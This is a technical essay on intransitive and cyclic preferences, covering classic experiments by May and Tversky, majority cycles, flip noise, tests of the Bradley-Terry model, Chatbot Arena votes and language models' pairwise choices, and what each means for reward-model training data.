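| C | 124 | 2 |

The employer picks A over B and B over C for their experience, because each pair is only two IQ points apart. A and C are four points apart, so the employer picks C over A for the higher IQ. Psychologists call this kind of rule a lexicographic semiorder.

People can also choose in a circle without ignoring anything. In a more general model, Tversky has a person compare two options one attribute at a time, convert each difference into an advantage or a disadvantage, and add these up. Option *x* wins if

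$$\sum_i \phi_i\big(u_i(x)-u_i(y)\big)>0$$

Here *u<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) is the value of *x* on attribute *i*, and φ<sub>i</sub> is the function that converts differences on that attribute. If each φ<sub>i</sub> just multiplies the difference by a weight, the sum splits into a total for *x* minus a total for *y*. Each option's total is its reward, so no cycle is possible. Tversky proves that with three or more attributes, transitivity is guaranteed only in this case. With two attributes the functions may curve, but the guarantee still requires both to have the same shape apart from a change of units.

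*Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (May, 1954) also argued that judging by many criteria leads to circular preferences. In May's experiment, 62 college students chose between three hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. The partners had the following scores, from 3 for the best to 1 for the worst.

| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
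| X | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Y | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Z | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A student who counts the criteria on which each partner is better will choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, each by two criteria to one. A student who squares the differences, so that one big weakness outweighs two small strengths, will choose Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z. Adding up the scores gives every partner a total of 6, so there is no cycle.

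### What May and Tversky found

Seventeen of May's 62 students chose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, and none chose the reverse cycle. The majority votes formed the same cycle: X beat Y by 39 votes to 23, Y beat Z by 57 to 5, and Z beat X by 33 to 29.

Each student answered only once per pair, so we can't tell whether the seventeen who chose in a circle, all in the same direction, had intransitive preferences or just wavered. Suppose that all the students had the same choice probabilities, equal to the class's vote shares, and that each answer was an independent draw. We would then expect about 19 cycles in that direction and one in the other, which is close to what happened.

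The partners were also imaginary, and choices between imaginary options may not reveal much about real choices. Economists had raised this objection two decades earlier, after the psychologist Louis Thurstone asked a woman to choose between imaginary bundles of hats, shoes and overcoats (Moscati, 2004, *Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory*).

Tversky dealt with both problems by repeating each question many times and letting people play one of their chosen gambles for money. The five gambles ran from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00, in steps of 1/24 and 25 cents. Each card gave the prize in figures but showed the probability only as the shaded part of a disc. Tversky expected some people to ignore the small difference in probability between neighbouring gambles and take the bigger prize, but to take the better odds when the gambles were far apart.

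Eighteen Harvard undergraduates took a short screening test, and the eight who showed signs of this pattern went on to the main experiment. Each of them compared every pair 20 times over five weekly sessions. The first participant's choices fit the expected pattern.

| Comparison | Share of choices |
|---|---|
| *a* over *b* | 75% |
| *b* over *c* | 85% |
| *c* over *d* | 80% |
| *d* over *e* | 85% |
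| *e* over *a* | 85% |

Six of the eight participants had majority cycles, all in the predicted direction, and five of the six were statistically significant by Tversky's test. One participant described picking the higher prize when the gambles were close and the higher probability when they were far apart. When asked whether this could lead to intransitive choices, the participant replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

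The effect depended on the spacing of the gambles. In a separate group of 36 students, 13 met the screening criterion with the original gambles, but only six did when Tversky doubled the steps in probability.

In a second experiment, 15 students, again chosen from 36 by a screening test, compared college applicants using their scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. Tversky adjusted the scores to the size of difference each student seemed to ignore. About 31% of triples were intransitive, compared with the 20% expected from random variation around transitive preferences and the 30% expected from the threshold rule.

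Tversky tested whether experimenters could produce reliable cycles, not how common they are. His paper lists seven earlier studies, including May's, that found no significant majority cycles in people's preferences. Even though his options were designed to produce cycles, more than half the volunteers in each experiment failed the screening test.

### Can changing rankings explain the cycles?

A student offers an adviser a choice of two meeting places, three times a week. Over many weeks, the adviser chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. This is because the adviser teaches in a different building each day and always picks the closer meeting place.

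Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober use this story in *Transitivity of preferences* to argue that Tversky's test can't show that a person's preferences are intransitive. The adviser has a strict ranking at every moment, but the ranking changes from day to day, and the combined choices form a majority cycle. They propose testing whether any mixture of rankings could produce a person's choices. For three options, a mixture requires the probabilities around the circle to add up to at most 2, the same limit that ruled out a mixture for 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6.

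A similar limit applies to Tversky's first participant. A ranking can agree with at most four of the five steps in the table, so under any mixture of rankings the five shares should add up to no more than 4, but they add up to 4.1. Regenwetter and colleagues calculate that chance alone would produce a discrepancy at least this large about a third of the time. Six of Tversky's eight participants exceeded the limits for a mixture of rankings, but only one did so by a statistically significant amount. May's class was also close to its limit of 2, with shares that add up to 2.08.

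They then applied the test to 107 sets of choices pooled across people, including May's. Twelve exceeded the limits, four of them significantly, which is about what chance would produce. They also repeated Tversky's gambles at 2007 prices with 18 unscreened students and added two new sets of gambles. Each student compared every pair 20 times. Of the 54 data sets, only two differed significantly from a mixture of rankings, and both came from the same student.

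When they simulated choices from 1,000 randomly selected sets of probabilities that broke the limits, the test detected 77% of them. But random probabilities will often break the limits by a wide margin. The test may be much less likely to detect a person like Tversky's first participant, who only just exceeds the limits.

Regenwetter and colleagues also object to counting cycles as a measure of intransitivity. Someone might prefer the larger of any two numbers from 0 to 101, with one exception. Preferring 0 to 2 would create one cycle, while preferring 0 to 101 would create 100, although in both cases a single reversal would restore a perfect ranking.

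For a reward model, it may not matter much whether the adviser's preferences are "really" transitive. The choice probabilities still form a majority cycle, so no single set of rewards can reproduce them. A model given the adviser's teaching location that day could easily reproduce them. A mixture of rankings therefore suggests that the model lacks an input. If the cycle persisted in every situation, however, no extra information about the situation could help.

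### Replies and later experiments

Researchers had already questioned Tversky's statistics. According to Regenwetter and colleagues, Iverson and Falmagne found in 1985 that only one of Tversky's majority cycles was significant when tested correctly. In 2005, Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson used Bayesian methods to compare several models, and their results supported Tversky, but they didn't include mixtures of rankings among the models.

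The mixture test has its own weakness. It assumes that people draw a new ranking for every choice, as Birnbaum (2011) points out in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*. Birnbaum instead proposes that people keep the same preferences for a whole block of questions but sometimes make errors.

The difference matters because cycles may not show up in the totals. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A in half of the sessions, and the exact reverse in the other half. Each response then wins 50% of the time in every pair, which fits a mixture of rankings, even though the person never had a transitive preference. We could detect this only by looking at the answers within each session. Regenwetter and colleagues acknowledge that a mixture of intransitive preferences might also explain their data, but prefer the simpler model.

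Later experiments disagree about how common cycles are. *Risky Decision Making* (2016) lists three attempts that failed to reproduce Tversky's pattern. Birnbaum (2010) found few people whose choices between gambles fitted any lexicographic semiorder. But in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences* (2020), Ranyard, Taylor and colleagues fitted a simplified version of Tversky's attribute-by-attribute model to six replications and reported that many individuals had predictable majority cycles. These results conflict less than they seem to, because someone can have a majority cycle and still fit a mixture of rankings, as the adviser does.

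In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) designed gambles that could produce a preference cycle in a different way. Suppose each of three gambles pays one of three equally likely prizes.

| Gamble | Possible prizes | Average prize |
|---|---|---|
| A | $2, $4, $9 | $5 |
| B | $1, $6, $8 | $5 |
| C | $3, $5, $7 | $5 |

Three gambles can be set up so that, when they are played separately, A pays more than B with probability 5/9, B pays more than C with probability 5/9, and C pays more than A with probability 5/9. Someone who always takes the gamble more likely to pay more will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Butler and Pogrebna looked for cycles of this kind and concluded that some people's preferences are predictably intransitive, even allowing for random but transitive choice.

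Wang, He and He, in *Transitive mate preferences*, found the opposite for choices between romantic partners, the subject of May's experiment. They asked people to choose repeatedly between potential partners for short-term and long-term relationships. All four transitive models they tested explained the choices better than the four models that allow cycles.

On this evidence, strong, stable cycles in one person's preferences are uncommon, at least for gambles and romantic partners. Experimenters produce them most easily when each option in a series is slightly better than the last on one attribute and slightly worse on another. Two answers from similar language models may well differ in this way, with one slightly more accurate and the other slightly clearer, but none of these experiments asked people to compare long texts.

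Labellers may also have no settled preference between such answers. Regenwetter and colleagues warn that forcing people to choose when they are nearly indifferent easily produces false majority cycles in small samples. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that annotators often make up a judgement on the spot, especially about values. Removing highly inconsistent annotators from the data changed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The study measured inconsistency, not cycles, but it suggests that much of the variation in labels may not reflect lasting preferences.

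### How consistent people produce a majority cycle

Groups can have majority cycles even if every member has a fixed ranking. In Condorcet's example, three voters rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two-thirds of them prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The majorities are the same in a population split equally between these rankings. May's marriage partners have the same structure, with rankings by intelligence, looks and wealth in place of the three groups' rankings.

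Real populations will also contain people with the other three possible rankings. A person who ranks the responses C, B, A cancels out one who ranks them A, B, C, because they disagree about every pair. Once all such opposites cancel out, a majority cycle remains if the remaining rankings are the three in Condorcet's example, or their three opposites, and each of the three groups is smaller than the other two combined.

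Liu and colleagues drew the shares of the six rankings at random, with every mix equally likely, and found a majority cycle in about 6% of the mixes (the exact figure for a large population is 1/16). The rate among real populations may differ, because people's opinions aren't drawn uniformly from all possible mixes. People who mostly agree on quality will have cycles far less often, while three groups with sharply different standards could have them much more often.

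### When majority cycles cannot happen

Suppose people disagree only about how long an answer should be. Each person has an ideal length and likes an answer less the further it is from that ideal. Preferences like these are called single-peaked, and the economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that they can't produce a majority cycle.

To see why, take a short, a medium and a long answer. Nobody ranks the medium one last, because anyone who finds it too long likes the long one even less, and anyone who finds it too short likes the short one even less. If a majority prefers the short answer to the medium one, everyone in that majority must rank them short, medium, long, so the majority preferences follow that order too. Likewise, if a majority prefers the long answer to the medium one, the majority preferences follow the order long, medium, short. Otherwise the medium answer beats both of the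 others, so there is no cycle. With more answers and no exact ties, checking every set of three is enough, because if there is a majority cycle, some three of the answers in it also form one.

In Condorcet's example, each response is somebody's last choice, so no arrangement of the responses on a line makes everyone's preferences single-peaked. People who care about both length and tone may not have single-peaked preferences either, because responses that differ in two qualities can't generally be placed on one line.

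Even when preferences are single-peaked, a Bradley-Terry model may not fit them. Suppose 40% of people rank the answers short, medium, long from best to worst, 20% rank them medium, short, long, and 40% rank them long, medium, short. Then 60% prefer medium to short and 60% prefer short to long. From those two rates, the model predicts that 69% prefer medium to long, but only 60% do.

Majority cycles occur in real votes. Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Kurrild-Klitgaard, which found one in a poll of Danish voters about who should be prime minister. A 2014 review by Adrian Van Deemen found majority cycles in 25 of 265 elections from earlier research, or about 9%. Many of these were small votes, and researchers may be more likely to study votes in which they suspect a cycle, so the rate in ordinary elections could be lower. Candidates also often differ along a single political dimension,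 which makes cycles less likely. Responses to an open-ended prompt can differ in many ways at once, so elections are only a rough guide to how often preferences between responses form cycles.

### Are cycles almost certain among many responses?

Liu and colleagues prove that if at least three labellers each rank *n* responses at random, with every ranking equally likely, then

$$P(\text{majority cycle})\geq 1-c_1e^{-c_2n}$$

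for some positive constants *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub>. The probability of a cycle somewhere among the responses therefore approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows.

With three labellers, a given set of three responses forms a majority cycle with probability 1/18. We can split 300 responses into 100 separate sets of three. The labellers' rankings within each set are independent of those in the others, so the chance that none of the sets forms a cycle is (17/18)<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.3%. Cycles can also involve responses from different sets, so the chance that the 300 responses contain no cycle at all is no higher than this.

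Real responses aren't all equally good, so Liu and colleagues extend the theorem to the Luce model. Each response has a positive weight, and a labeller ranks the responses by repeatedly drawing one of those that remain, with probability proportional to its weight. They assume that all weights stay between two fixed positive limits, however many responses there are. The probability of a cycle still approaches one exponentially fast, at a rate that may depend on the limits and the number of labellers.

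However, the pairwise preferences in this model are exactly Bradley-Terry. To find out whether a labeller ranks response *i* above response *j*, we can ignore every draw until one of the two comes up. At that point the odds are λ<sub>i</sub> to λ<sub>j</sub>, whatever else remains, so

$$P(i\succ j)=\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\lambda_j}$$

Every cycle sum is therefore zero in the population the labellers come from, and that population has no majority cycle. The theorem's cycles occur only in the finite panel's votes.

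For example, if three responses have Bradley-Terry weights of 4, 2 and 1, two-thirds of the population prefer the first to the second, two-thirds prefer the second to the third, and 80% prefer the first to the third. A panel of three labellers has a majority cycle about 2.5% of the time, and a panel of 101 has one less than 0.1% of the time.

Equal weights are an exception, because increasing the panel from three labellers to a very large number raises the probability of a cycle among three responses from 5.6% to about 8.8%. But with equal weights the population is split evenly on every pair, so chance decides the panel's majorities, and the correct reward model would give all three responses the same reward.

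In the theorem, the number of labellers stays fixed while the number of responses grows. Because the weights stay within fixed limits, more and more responses are nearly tied, and a small panel will get some of those close comparisons wrong. One cycle among hundreds of responses is enough for the theorem's conclusion to hold, even if the cycle involves three answers that are almost equally good.

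Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models will, with high probability, fail to capture human preferences accurately. This follows if the panel is the whole group whose preferences matter, such as a committee of three. But developers usually treat labellers as a sample from a larger population, in which case the cycles are sampling error. A Bradley-Terry model trained on enough labellers would recover the population's preferences exactly. The theorem is therefore not evidence that large populations have majority cycles.

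Their result about Condorcet winners has the same limitation. They show that with three labellers, the chance that one response beats all the others falls roughly as 1/√*n*. In the population, the response with the highest weight always beats all the others, unless another has the same weight.

### Uneven attention

Labels can also break the cycle-sum condition when everyone would agree on the same ranking after enough thought. In the model that Xing proposes, a labeller weighs the benefit of choosing correctly against the effort of finding out which response is better. The log odds of a choice are

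$$\ell=\eta+\beta\Delta$$

where Δ is the reward gap that the labeller would see after careful thought, β is the attention paid to the comparison, and η is a leaning towards one response that doesn't depend on its quality. Both β and η can vary from pair to pair.

In the earlier case, labellers notice only half the gap between A and C, perhaps because C's main error is hard to spot next to A. With true rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and no leanings, the log odds are 1 for A over B, B over C and A over C. The cycle sum is 1, but there's no majority cycle and nobody has intransitive values.

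Reduced attention can't create a majority cycle by itself, but a bias that affects only some pairs can. For example, if always showing C first when it is compared with A adds 1.5 to the log odds of choosing C, 62% of labellers choose C over A. The votes then form a majority cycle, even though every labeller would rank the responses A, B, C after careful thought.

Xing's labeller judges every pair by the same reward but sees some gaps in it less clearly than others. Tversky's employer also pays uneven attention, but to attributes. When two applicants' IQ scores are close, the employer ignores the difference and decides on experience, which can favour the applicant with the lower score. The employer's choices can therefore form a majority cycle without the kind of leaning that η represents.

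Xing's evidence on attention comes from an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The correct answers were known, so Xing could measure how strongly each person responded to the same true difference. The most responsive person responded six times as strongly as the least responsive. If people like these label different pairs, their combined labels can have non-zero cycle sums even though they all agree on the ranking.

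People were also more likely to choose the bar they had looked at longer. An extra second of looking at a bar was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it, almost as much as one step of real difference between the bars. This might be the kind of leaning in Xing's model, but people may also look longer at a bar because they have already begun to choose it. The task shows that attention varies between people, but it had a correct answer and took a couple of seconds, so it doesn't show how much attention varies when people compare two long responses.

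## How can intransitive preferences be told apart from noisy labels?

Suppose everyone agrees that A is better than B and B is better than C, but flip noise reverses each label with probability *e*. One label per pair can then form a cycle in two ways. If only the label on A and C is wrong, the labels are A over B, B over C and C over A. If only that label is right, the cycle runs the other way. The chance of a label cycle is therefore

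$$(1-e)^2e+e^2(1-e)=e(1-e)$$

Label noise alone makes 9% of triples cyclic at a flip rate of 10%, 19% at 25%, and 25% when every label is a coin toss. A share of cyclic triples up to 25% is therefore not enough by itself to show that preferences are intransitive, since some flip rate would produce the same share.

A share of label cycles well above 25% rules out strong stochastic transitivity as well as label flips alone. Under strong stochastic transitivity, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at least as often as in the stronger of those two comparisons, and the expected share of label cycles never exceeds 25%. But preferences with a majority cycle can barely exceed that limit. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.55, the expected share is 25.75%.

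### The direction of the cycles

The frequency of cycles in each direction is more informative than the total frequency. The table shows how often one label per pair forms a cycle in each direction, for several sets of preferences.

| Preferences | A over B, B over C, C over A | Reverse cycle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict order A, B, C with 10% flips | 8.1% | 0.9% | 9.0% |
| Strict order A, B, C with 25% flips | 14.1% | 4.7% | 18.8% |
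| Bradley-Terry, reward gaps 1 and 1 | 6.4% | 6.4% | 12.7% |
| Bradley-Terry, reward gaps 2 and 2, with 20% flips | 11.2% | 5.8% | 17.0% |
| Coin tosses | 12.5% | 12.5% | 25.0% |
| Majority cycle, 0.55 at each step | 16.6% | 9.1% | 25.8% |
| Majority cycle, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 | 48.6% | 0.4% | 49.0% |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) is as likely as its reverse, so a surplus of one direction is evidence of intransitive preferences. The logarithm of the ratio of the two directions' probabilities equals the cycle sum. Researchers can detect a surplus only if they have several labels on the same three responses, or responses from three fixed sources, such as three chatbots. If every triple of responses is new and has one label per pair, calling one direction "forwards" is arbitrary.

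A surplus of cycles in one direction does not prove that preferences are intransitive. The first row has nine times as many cycles in one direction as in the other, even though everyone agrees on the order.

In May's experiment on marriage partners, 17 of 62 students chose in a circle, all in the same direction. If each student had followed a Bradley-Terry model, even a different one for each student, the chance of all 17 cycles running the same way would be 1 in 65,536. If each student instead had a strict ranking and answers flipped at the same rate on every pair, one direction could be more common, but on average no more than 4/27 of students, about 15%, would cycle in it. The actual share was 27%, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time if the three answers were independent, so such flips are an unlikely explanation. Strong transitivity is harder to rule out. Suppose a student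 is almost undecided between the first and second partners in a ranking, and between the second and third, but always picks the first over the third. That student would cycle in one direction almost 25% of the time, close to the share in May's class. Students could also have produced the result by changing criteria from one question to the next.

### Flip noise can break the Bradley-Terry model

Take three responses with rewards of 4, 2 and 0, and reverse 20% of the labels.

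| Comparison | True probability | True log odds | Recorded probability | Recorded log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.881 | 2 | 0.728 | 0.99 |
| B over C | 0.881 | 2 | 0.728 | 0.99 |
| A over C | 0.982 | 4 | 0.789 | 1.32 |

The recorded log odds don't add up, although the true ones do. From the first two recorded log odds, a Bradley-Terry model would predict that A wins 88% of labels against C, but A wins only 79%. The cycle sum is about 0.65 even though every majority is unchanged. Flips cause this by limiting how large the recorded log odds can be. With a flip rate of 20%, no response can win more than 80% of its labels, so no recorded log odds can exceed 1.39, and large gaps shrink more than small ones.

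With enough labels, a statistical test will correctly reject the Bradley-Terry model for these data, but the rejection is not evidence of intransitive preferences.

Strong transitivity still holds when labels are flipped at a fixed rate, because the flips lower every probability above one half but keep their order. It can fail if the rate varies from pair to pair. Researchers can therefore test three separate hypotheses: that log odds add up, that preferences are strongly transitive, and that no majority cycle exists. Only rejecting the last shows intransitivity. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) also lists moderate stochastic transitivity, which requires the probability that A beats C to be at least the smaller of the probabilities that A beats B and that B beats C. If A beats B with probability 0.9, B beats C with probability 0.7 and A beats C with probability 0.8, preferences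 are moderately but not strongly transitive.

### Counting cyclic triples

The oldest of the standard methods dates from 1940, when Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed a coefficient of consistency based on the number of cyclic triples. Singh and Davidov list several later refinements. Nobody has to inspect each triple to get the count. If a triple is not cyclic, exactly one of its responses beats both of the others. A response with *w* wins does this in *w*(*w*−1)/2 triples, so for *n* responses with one label on every pair

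$$\text{cyclic triples}=\frac{n(n-1)(n-2)}{6}-\sum_i\frac{w_i(w_i-1)}{2}$$

Five responses with 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 wins form 10 triples, of which 7 are consistent and 3 are cyclic. Five responses can have at most 5 cyclic triples, so the coefficient is 1 − 3/5, or 0.4, compared with 1 for a perfect ranking.

The usual benchmark for the number of cycles is coin tossing. For nine responses, which form 84 triples, coin tosses would give 21 cycles on average. A labeller with only eight is clearly not guessing. But we would also expect about eight from a labeller who has a strict ranking and makes mistakes 10% of the time, so we can't tell from the count alone whether the cycles come from mistakes.

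Cattelan describes research that uses transitivity to check how reliable experts are. This check works if the experts have a ranking in mind. The employer in Tversky's example, who ignores small differences in IQ, would score poorly despite giving the same answers every time.

Labelling each pair twice helps estimate how many cyclic triples noise alone would produce. With a strict ranking and a flip rate of *e*, two labels from the same person disagree with probability 2*e*(1−*e*), which is twice the expected share of cyclic triples. If repeated labels disagree 18% of the time, flips should make 9% of triples cyclic, and a much larger share would need another explanation. If mistakes are concentrated in close comparisons, as in a Bradley-Terry model, cycles are rarer for the same rate of disagreement. For three items with rewards spaced 1 apart, repeated labels disagree 33% of the time on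 average, but only 13% of triples are cyclic.

Majority votes can also form a cycle by chance. If three responses are equally good and a separate group of 101 people labels each pair, each majority is random, so the three majorities form a cycle a quarter of the time.

### Testing the Bradley-Terry model directly

*Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (Makur and Singh, 2024) presents a test with proven error rates. The method can be pictured as a marker that moves between responses. At each step, a rival response is chosen at random, and the marker moves there with a probability proportional to how often people prefer the rival. In the long run, the marker spends a share π<sub>i</sub> of its time on response *i*, and this share is larger for better responses.

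If a Bradley-Terry model holds, the marker moves from *i* to *j* as often as from *j* to *i*. For every compared pair it follows that

$$(\pi_i+\pi_j)\,P(j\succ i)-\pi_j=0$$

In an even cycle with probabilities of 2/3, the marker spends a third of its time on each response but moves around the cycle more often in one direction than the other. The left side is then 1/9 or −1/9 for each pair instead of zero. The test estimates this value for each pair, squares the estimates and adds them up.

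Sampling error makes the square of an estimated probability too high on average. Makur and Singh remove this bias by estimating *P*² as *Z*(*Z*−1)/(*k*(*k*−1)), where *Z* is the number of wins in *k* labels. With a single label the formula divides by zero, so the test needs at least two labels per pair, which most preference data for reward models doesn't have.

When people compare every pair, the smallest average deviation that the test can detect is proportional to 1/√(*nk*), where *n* is the number of responses and *k* is the number of labels per pair. Quadrupling either number halves the detectable deviation. No other test can do better by more than a constant factor.

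This result is less encouraging when cycles are rare. In the hardest case constructed, each response has even odds against every opponent but one. Adding responses only makes these uneven pairs a smaller part of the average. Finding them takes more labels on each pair.

The test can also reject the model because of the order in which people see the responses. Makur and Singh treat "*i* against *j*" and "*j* against *i*" as separate contests, like home and away matches in football. One part of their measure of deviation captures the home advantage, and the other captures how far the marker's moves are from balancing. For text, the home advantage would be a preference for whichever response comes first. Researchers who want to detect cycles need to separate these two parts, or show each pair equally often in both orders and pool the results.

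### Simulating what noise would produce

Many tests use a simulated null distribution. Researchers fit a model without cycles, use it to generate artificial data sets with as many labels per pair as the real data, and measure the apparent cycles in each. If the real data are more cyclic than nearly all the simulations, sampling noise around that model is an unlikely explanation. The test rejects only the model that generated the simulations, so flips, changing criteria and intransitive preferences can all lead it to reject a Bradley-Terry model without flips.

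Okahara and colleagues use a Bayesian model with a cyclic component, most of which is assumed to be close to zero unless the data indicate otherwise. The model gives a probability that the preferences are weakly, moderately or strongly transitive. This suits the problem better than a single test of the Bradley-Terry model, because it distinguishes preferences that don't fit any set of scores from preferences that can't be ranked at all. They applied the model to dominance contests between animals, not to text.

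### Are votes between chatbots more cyclic than chance?

Xing ran a simulated test on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. The full data set had 57,477 votes on 64 chatbots. Xing dropped ties, which made up 31% of the votes, and kept pairs with at least 100 decisive votes. The largest connected group had 32 chatbots, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. Scores for 32 chatbots determine 31 independent differences, so the log odds of the 74 pairs can be cyclic in 43 independent ways.

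Xing calculated the cyclic component's share of the squared log odds, fitted a Bradley-Terry model, simulated the votes 2,000 times and recalculated the share for each simulation.

| | Cyclic share |
|---|---|
| Actual votes | 4.2% |
| Average of the simulations | 2.5% |
| Exceeded by 5% of simulations | 3.5% |

Only 0.8% of simulations were as cyclic as the real votes (*p* = 0.008). A second test, based on how well the scores predict the votes, gave almost the same result (*p* = 0.007). So no single score per chatbot explains these votes, at least if each vote is an independent draw.

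The effect is small. The best scores lose 0.0034 bits per comparison relative to using each pair's own vote share. For scale, a coin toss carries 1 bit. Some of that loss is noise, because a pair's vote share also fits its random variation. Correcting for this leaves about 0.0013 bits. The uncorrected loss is 0.0024 in the units of the training loss, about half the extra loss from a three-way cycle with probabilities of 0.55.

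The result depends somewhat on which votes count. The *p*-value rose to 0.046 with a minimum of 50 votes per pair instead of 100, and stayed at 0.008 with a minimum of 200. Counting each tie as half a win for both chatbots raised it to 0.06 on the same pairs, and adding pairs with few votes raised it further. Xing suggests that ties dilute the signal. But ties could equally mean that many people see no difference between the answers, and dropping them would then make preferences look stronger than they are.

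Flip noise probably explains little of the excess. Most of these contests were fairly close, and flips shrink small log odds by almost the same factor. If three chatbots have rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and 20% of the labels flip, the recorded log odds are about as large as the typical ones in the Arena data, but the cyclic share is only 0.5%. The cyclic share in the actual votes exceeded the simulated average by 1.7 percentage points.

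Pooling different prompts is a more likely cause. Suppose half the prompts are about coding, where A's Bradley-Terry score is 4 higher than B's and C's, and half are about writing, where C's score is 4 lower than A's and B's. Across all votes, A then beats B 74% of the time, and B beats C 74% of the time. From these two rates, the model predicts that A beats C in 89% of votes, but the actual rate is 98%. The combined votes don't fit a Bradley-Terry model even though the votes for each kind of prompt fit one perfectly.

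This limits what we can conclude from the Arena result about reward models, which read the prompt and score each response separately. Xing rejected the assumption that each chatbot has one score, which is much stronger than the assumption that each response has one reward. The data also combine votes from different people. The strongest single cycle of three was about three standard errors from zero, which is unremarkable among so many. The test therefore found a departure from the Bradley-Terry model but did not establish a majority cycle.

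### Do language models have several rankings?

Language models are convenient subjects for tests that need repeated choices because they can answer the same question many times without fatigue and, if each question starts a new conversation, without being influenced by earlier answers. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested seven models whose weights anyone can download. Each model compared all 1,225 pairs of 50 items in each of four tasks: which city has more people, which isotope has the longer half-life, which joke is funnier, and which person a runaway car should hit. The last task comes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars. The models compared each pair repeatedly, with four versions of the instructions and both orders of presentation.

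Chawla and colleagues tested strong transitivity. They sorted items by Borda score, then measured how far, in each triple, the preference for the first item over the third fell short of the stronger of the other two preferences. For the simulations, they assumed that the chance of choosing one item over another rises with the difference in their Borda scores, following the best-fitting curve. Flipping labels at a fixed rate only flattens this curve, so the simulations allow for such noise and are a fairer comparison than a plain Bradley-Terry model.

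Nearly every combination of model and task departed from the simulations, and the violations remained when the researchers held the instructions and the order fixed. With both fixed, the violations were almost absent in one case, Qwen 3.6 35B comparing cities, where the average shortfall exceeded the simulated one by 0.02 percentage points. For OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas, the excess was about 9 points. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

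That example is a cycle, but the test is for violations of strong transitivity, which can occur without one. If A is preferred to B with probability 0.9, B to C with 0.9, and A to C with only 0.8, strong transitivity fails but the ranking is still clear. The simulations also cover only some strongly transitive preferences. For example, the car buyers who weigh fuel economy and comfort have strongly transitive preferences that no curve applied to score differences can describe. Chawla and colleagues justify approximating the underlying scores with Borda scores only when the underlying scores are close together.

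The letters used to label the options could also produce what looks like a stable preference. The published procedure randomly draws two letters for each pair of items and keeps them for every repetition, so a model that favours one of those letters will lean towards the same item each time it sees that pair. Chawla and colleagues checked the effects of instructions and order separately, but not the effect of the letters. Drawing new ones for each repetition would settle whether the letters are a cause.

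Their own explanation is that a model contains several rankings and draws on a different one each time. They fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry models, each with some probability of answering at random. When they held out all comparisons of some pairs, the mixture usually predicted them at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry model. The largest gains were on isotopes and moral dilemmas.

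They also fitted the mixture to human answers from the Moral Machine and found three rankings.

| Share of human choices | Whom the ranking protects |
|---|---|
| 59% | Children and pregnant women |
| 26% | Law-abiding and high-status people, such as doctors and executives |
| 15% | No clear pattern reported |

Gemma 4 31B had a single ranking on this task, which resembled the largest human one (rank correlation of 0.68). The human rankings may well belong to different people, as in Condorcet's example. The data can't show whether any one person switched between them, because the analysis pools everyone's answers.

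The mixture doesn't explain all the violations. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fit found essentially one ranking, yet all eight showed significant violations of strong transitivity. For OLMo 3 7B on isotopes, the fit found one ranking but the excess shortfall was nearly 8 points, which a single Bradley-Terry model with random answers can't produce. Two other fits used almost all of the five rankings allowed, and the method recovered rankings less accurately in simulations with five true rankings. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that errors shared between comparisons could look like extra rankings, and that they have no independent evidence that the rankings exist inside the models.

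The factual tasks show that repeating comparisons can't separate stable errors from stable preferences. Denver is the 19th-largest city in the United States, but DeepSeek-R1 14B placed it 41st of the 50 cities in its main ranking and third in two others, which have a combined weight of 41%. A city has only one population, so these placements are mistakes, but they recur. More repetitions would measure them more precisely without revealing that they are mistakes. We can look up a city's population, but we can't look up the right answer for jokes or chatbot responses, so a stable error there looks the same as a stable preference.

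### What repeated labels show about people

If 60% of people choose A over B, each person might choose A 60% of the time, or 60% of people might always choose A and the rest always B. Two randomly chosen people would disagree 48% of the time in either case, so agreement between annotators can't separate the two explanations. Asking the same person twice can, because the two answers would differ 48% of the time in the first case and never in the second.

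Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such repetitions in two data sets of ratings from 0 to 100. In PRISM, which covers conversations with chatbots, they found 683 cases in which one person had rated identical or nearly identical items, and the ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of them. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, the ratings differed by that much in 36% of 673 cases, but these prompts were similar rather than identical, and some differed in how harmful they were.

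One PRISM annotator rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, one annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the same request worded differently. Among pairs of prompts that meant the same thing, 17% of ratings differed by more than 30 points.

Ghafouri and colleagues then sorted 44 inconsistent ratings of identical PRISM exchanges by likely cause. From their own reading of the content, they judged that 57% of these ratings involved content that gave no basis for a preference, such as greetings, and that 32% involved content people could reasonably judge in more than one way.

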